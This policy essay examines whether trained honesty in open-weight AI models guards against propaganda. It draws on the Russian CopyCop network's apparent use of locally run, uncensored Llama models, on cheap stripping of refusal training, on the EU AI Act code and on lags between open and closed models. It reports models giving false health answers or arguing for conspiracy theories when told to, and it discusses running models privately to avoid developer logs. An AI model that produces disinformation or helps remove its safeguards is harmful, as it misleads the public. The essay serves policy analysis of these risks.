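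CopyCop's reach also seems to have come mainly from its targeted stories and the pro-Russian influencers who promoted them. The network was publishing over 19,000 articles a month in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. Yet Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that CopyCop's AI-generated content had received little amplification on social media.

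It is unclear how much stripping helped. The analysts think local, uncensored models made CopyCop's work worse, because removing refusal can make a model less reliable at following instructions. Its operators apparently struggled to get text in the right format and published the model's stray remarks. But nobody compared these models with the original Llama, and small models make such mistakes even when their refusals are intact.

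The original model might not have refused much either. A related model, Llama 3.2-90B Vision, gave false health answers every time it was instructed to, and a request to rewrite a news story looks much more innocent. Running a model privately may have appealed mainly because Meta had no logs to read and no account to close.

CopyCop also has an advantage over persuasion by chatbot because it publishes its own stories and doesn't need its readers to post anything. In the conspiracy experiments, convincing people did little to make them willing to post about the theory.

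### Whether trained honesty should count

One view is that developers should disregard trained honesty when deciding whether to release a model, unless it survives tampering. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues took a similar position on safety training after cheaply removing it from one of Meta's Llama 2 models. They concluded that such training does not prevent misuse once the weights are public, and that developers should consider hostile fine-tuning before releasing a model.

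It is hard to dispute that a determined propagandist can get around trained truthfulness when the weights are public, because refusal is so easy to remove. A model's tendency to argue the other side may be harder to remove, but a developer has little reason to assume so without testing it.

The argument is much weaker for everyone else. Most people who talk to an open-weight model can't alter it, and many don't know they are using one. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses Chinese models, including customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. If honesty training prevented one misleading answer in every 10,000 exchanges (an invented rate), it would prevent eight a day at Airbnb, or about 2,900 a year.

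That benefit remains even if a propagandist could remove the honesty training from the same model. But the customers may not get all the honesty the developer trained into it, because a company can accidentally damage a model's honesty while customising it.

Anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights would therefore be sensible to count the benefit of honesty training to ordinary users, but to estimate the risk of deliberate misuse as if someone had removed that training. Ignoring the benefit would give developers less reason to train for honesty.

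The opposing view is that releasing a model adds little risk, because people who want false arguments can already get them. This view draws on a method from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what existing technology already creates. They found the research insufficient to say how large that risk was, so they did not claim it was small.

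Decent evidence supports the stronger claim in the case of persuasion. Three of the four newer models in the conspiracy experiments usually argued for the theories when told to, even with default safety settings. Someone who can get such arguments from a commercial model gains little by removing honesty training from an open model of similar ability. Many altered models are also already in circulation.

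But a propagandist may not be able to keep using a closed model that complies now. Its developer can detect the campaign, close the accounts and train the next version to behave differently. At least one developer has released a model, GPT-5.2, that usually argues against conspiracy theories. Dougan's apparent preference for his own servers suggests that some propagandists value being out of a developer's reach.

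The existence of stripped models is also a poor excuse for releasing a model that would be more persuasive once stripped. If each of five releases makes the best available stripped model 2 points more persuasive, each developer can truthfully say that its release added only 2 points, though together they add 10. Comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, as well as with its predecessor, would show the total increase.

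The two views can be combined, because one concerns which version of the model to test and the other what to compare it with. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared the result with existing models. It concluded that the release would add little to the dangerous capabilities of open models. A test for persuasion could work the same way, with real people talking to a model stripped of its honesty training and to the most persuasive alternatives. No developer appears to have published such a test.

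### What the EU rules ask

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The European Commission (2025) published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to meet these duties. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties it covers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as harmful manipulation, weapons such as chemical and biological ones, cyberattacks and loss of control.

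The code comes fairly close to requiring that safeguards survive tampering. It calls for protections that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure. It also requires developers to consider how they release the model and to leave a safety margin in case someone circumvents or disables the protections.

Two other requirements could supply some of the missing evidence about stripping. Developers must report how the model's risks with safeguards in place compare with its risks when its full abilities are drawn out. For manipulation, this could resemble comparing an honesty-trained model with a stripped one, if the developer tested both on people. Developers must also give enough independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, unless the model is similar to or safer than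 one already shown to be safe. That would give outside researchers the unconstrained model they need to calculate a recovery fraction.

The code is less useful once a model's weights are public. It sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust". Several of its suggested protections, such as filtering outputs or limiting access to vetted users, work only if the developer controls access to the model. The code also lists recalling a model as a possible response to unacceptable risk, but a developer can't recall weights that have already been copied to a server in Moscow. Its suggestion to monitor public forums, software repositories and social media is more practical, and resembles how Recorded Future investigated CopyCop.

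*GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter from early 2026, reports that the code had 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, which made the models CopyCop probably used, had not signed. Developers who don't sign still have to obey the Act, and full enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Act's duties also apply to open-source models with systemic risk.

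A model like CopyCop's would probably fall outside these duties because it is too small. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations of training compute. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^23 operations

That is about a fourteenth of the threshold.

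The rules on modified models are even less likely to apply to someone who strips a model's honesty training. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a person who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning the same Llama on 5 million tokens (10,000 examples of 500 tokens each) takes about a millionth of that threshold, and removing refusals can take even less.

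The Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A lower threshold would burden thousands of businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, and a covert influence network wouldn't comply anyway. So the duty to plan for stripping stays with the original developer, if the model is large enough for the duty to apply.

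### Developers' frameworks and the US House report

Developers have treated persuasion differently in their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped it from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, and said it would address it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a capability that could require extra safeguards. Both policies may have changed since.

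OpenAI's combination of usage limits, investigations and rules for model behaviour makes more sense for models it hosts. Usage limits and investigations can stop a customer with an account, but they do little about someone who runs gpt-oss privately. Only the behaviour rules are trained into the model that people download, and they stop working if someone removes that training.

A November 2026 report by the chairs of two US House committees focuses on Chinese open-weight models. In its foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that anyone can download such a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They say a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu. Their concern there is hacking, so the figure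 is not an estimate of what it would cost to restore persuasion for false claims.

The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, testing the models systematically, and requiring an inventory of the AI components in a product. The inventory could help ordinary users by showing which model they are talking to, and the tests could cover honesty. But none of these measures would stop a foreign propaganda network from downloading the weights.

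The chairs don't oppose open weights in general. They want the country to build its own open-weight models as an alternative to the Chinese ones. If those models were as capable and as easy to strip of honesty training, building them would not reduce the supply of persuasive models.

### How long a closed model's restraint protects

Honesty training can keep a closed model's persuasive ability from a propagandist only until an open-weight model matches it. Raschka (2026) estimated this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

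These figures change quickly. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. Of the earlier releases Raschka lists, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Another comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. If the private benchmarks are the better guide, the three-month estimate is too short.

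Suppose a new closed model could be the most persuasive in the world but, like GPT-5.2, argues against false claims. By Raschka's figure, an open-weight model with similar general ability would follow about three months later, and people would probably share altered copies within days of its release. If the open model also tended to argue against false claims, removing that tendency might take longer or fail, so the closed model's restraint could matter for longer than the three-month lag in ability suggests.

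None of these indexes measures persuasion, which may improve at a different pace. In the experiments on political opinions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from seven months earlier. At that rate of half a point a month, a propagandist whose model was three months behind would be about 1.5 points less persuasive. This is a rough estimate based on two versions of one model, but it suggests that a lag of a few months makes little difference.

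CopyCop was much more than three months behind. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so if the analysts identified the model correctly, it was ten months old when CopyCop published the article with the stray note. It was also far smaller than today's best open-weight models, some of which have over a trillion parameters and need much more expensive hardware. The network apparently didn't need a better model to rewrite the news, so restraint in the newest closed models would have made little difference to that work.

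The delay before open models catch up could matter more for a campaign that relies on long individual conversations, where newer models changed people's views more than GPT-4o did. If a closed model came out in September and no open model matched it until December, its trained truthfulness would have kept campaigns from using that extra persuasiveness for false claims in a November election.
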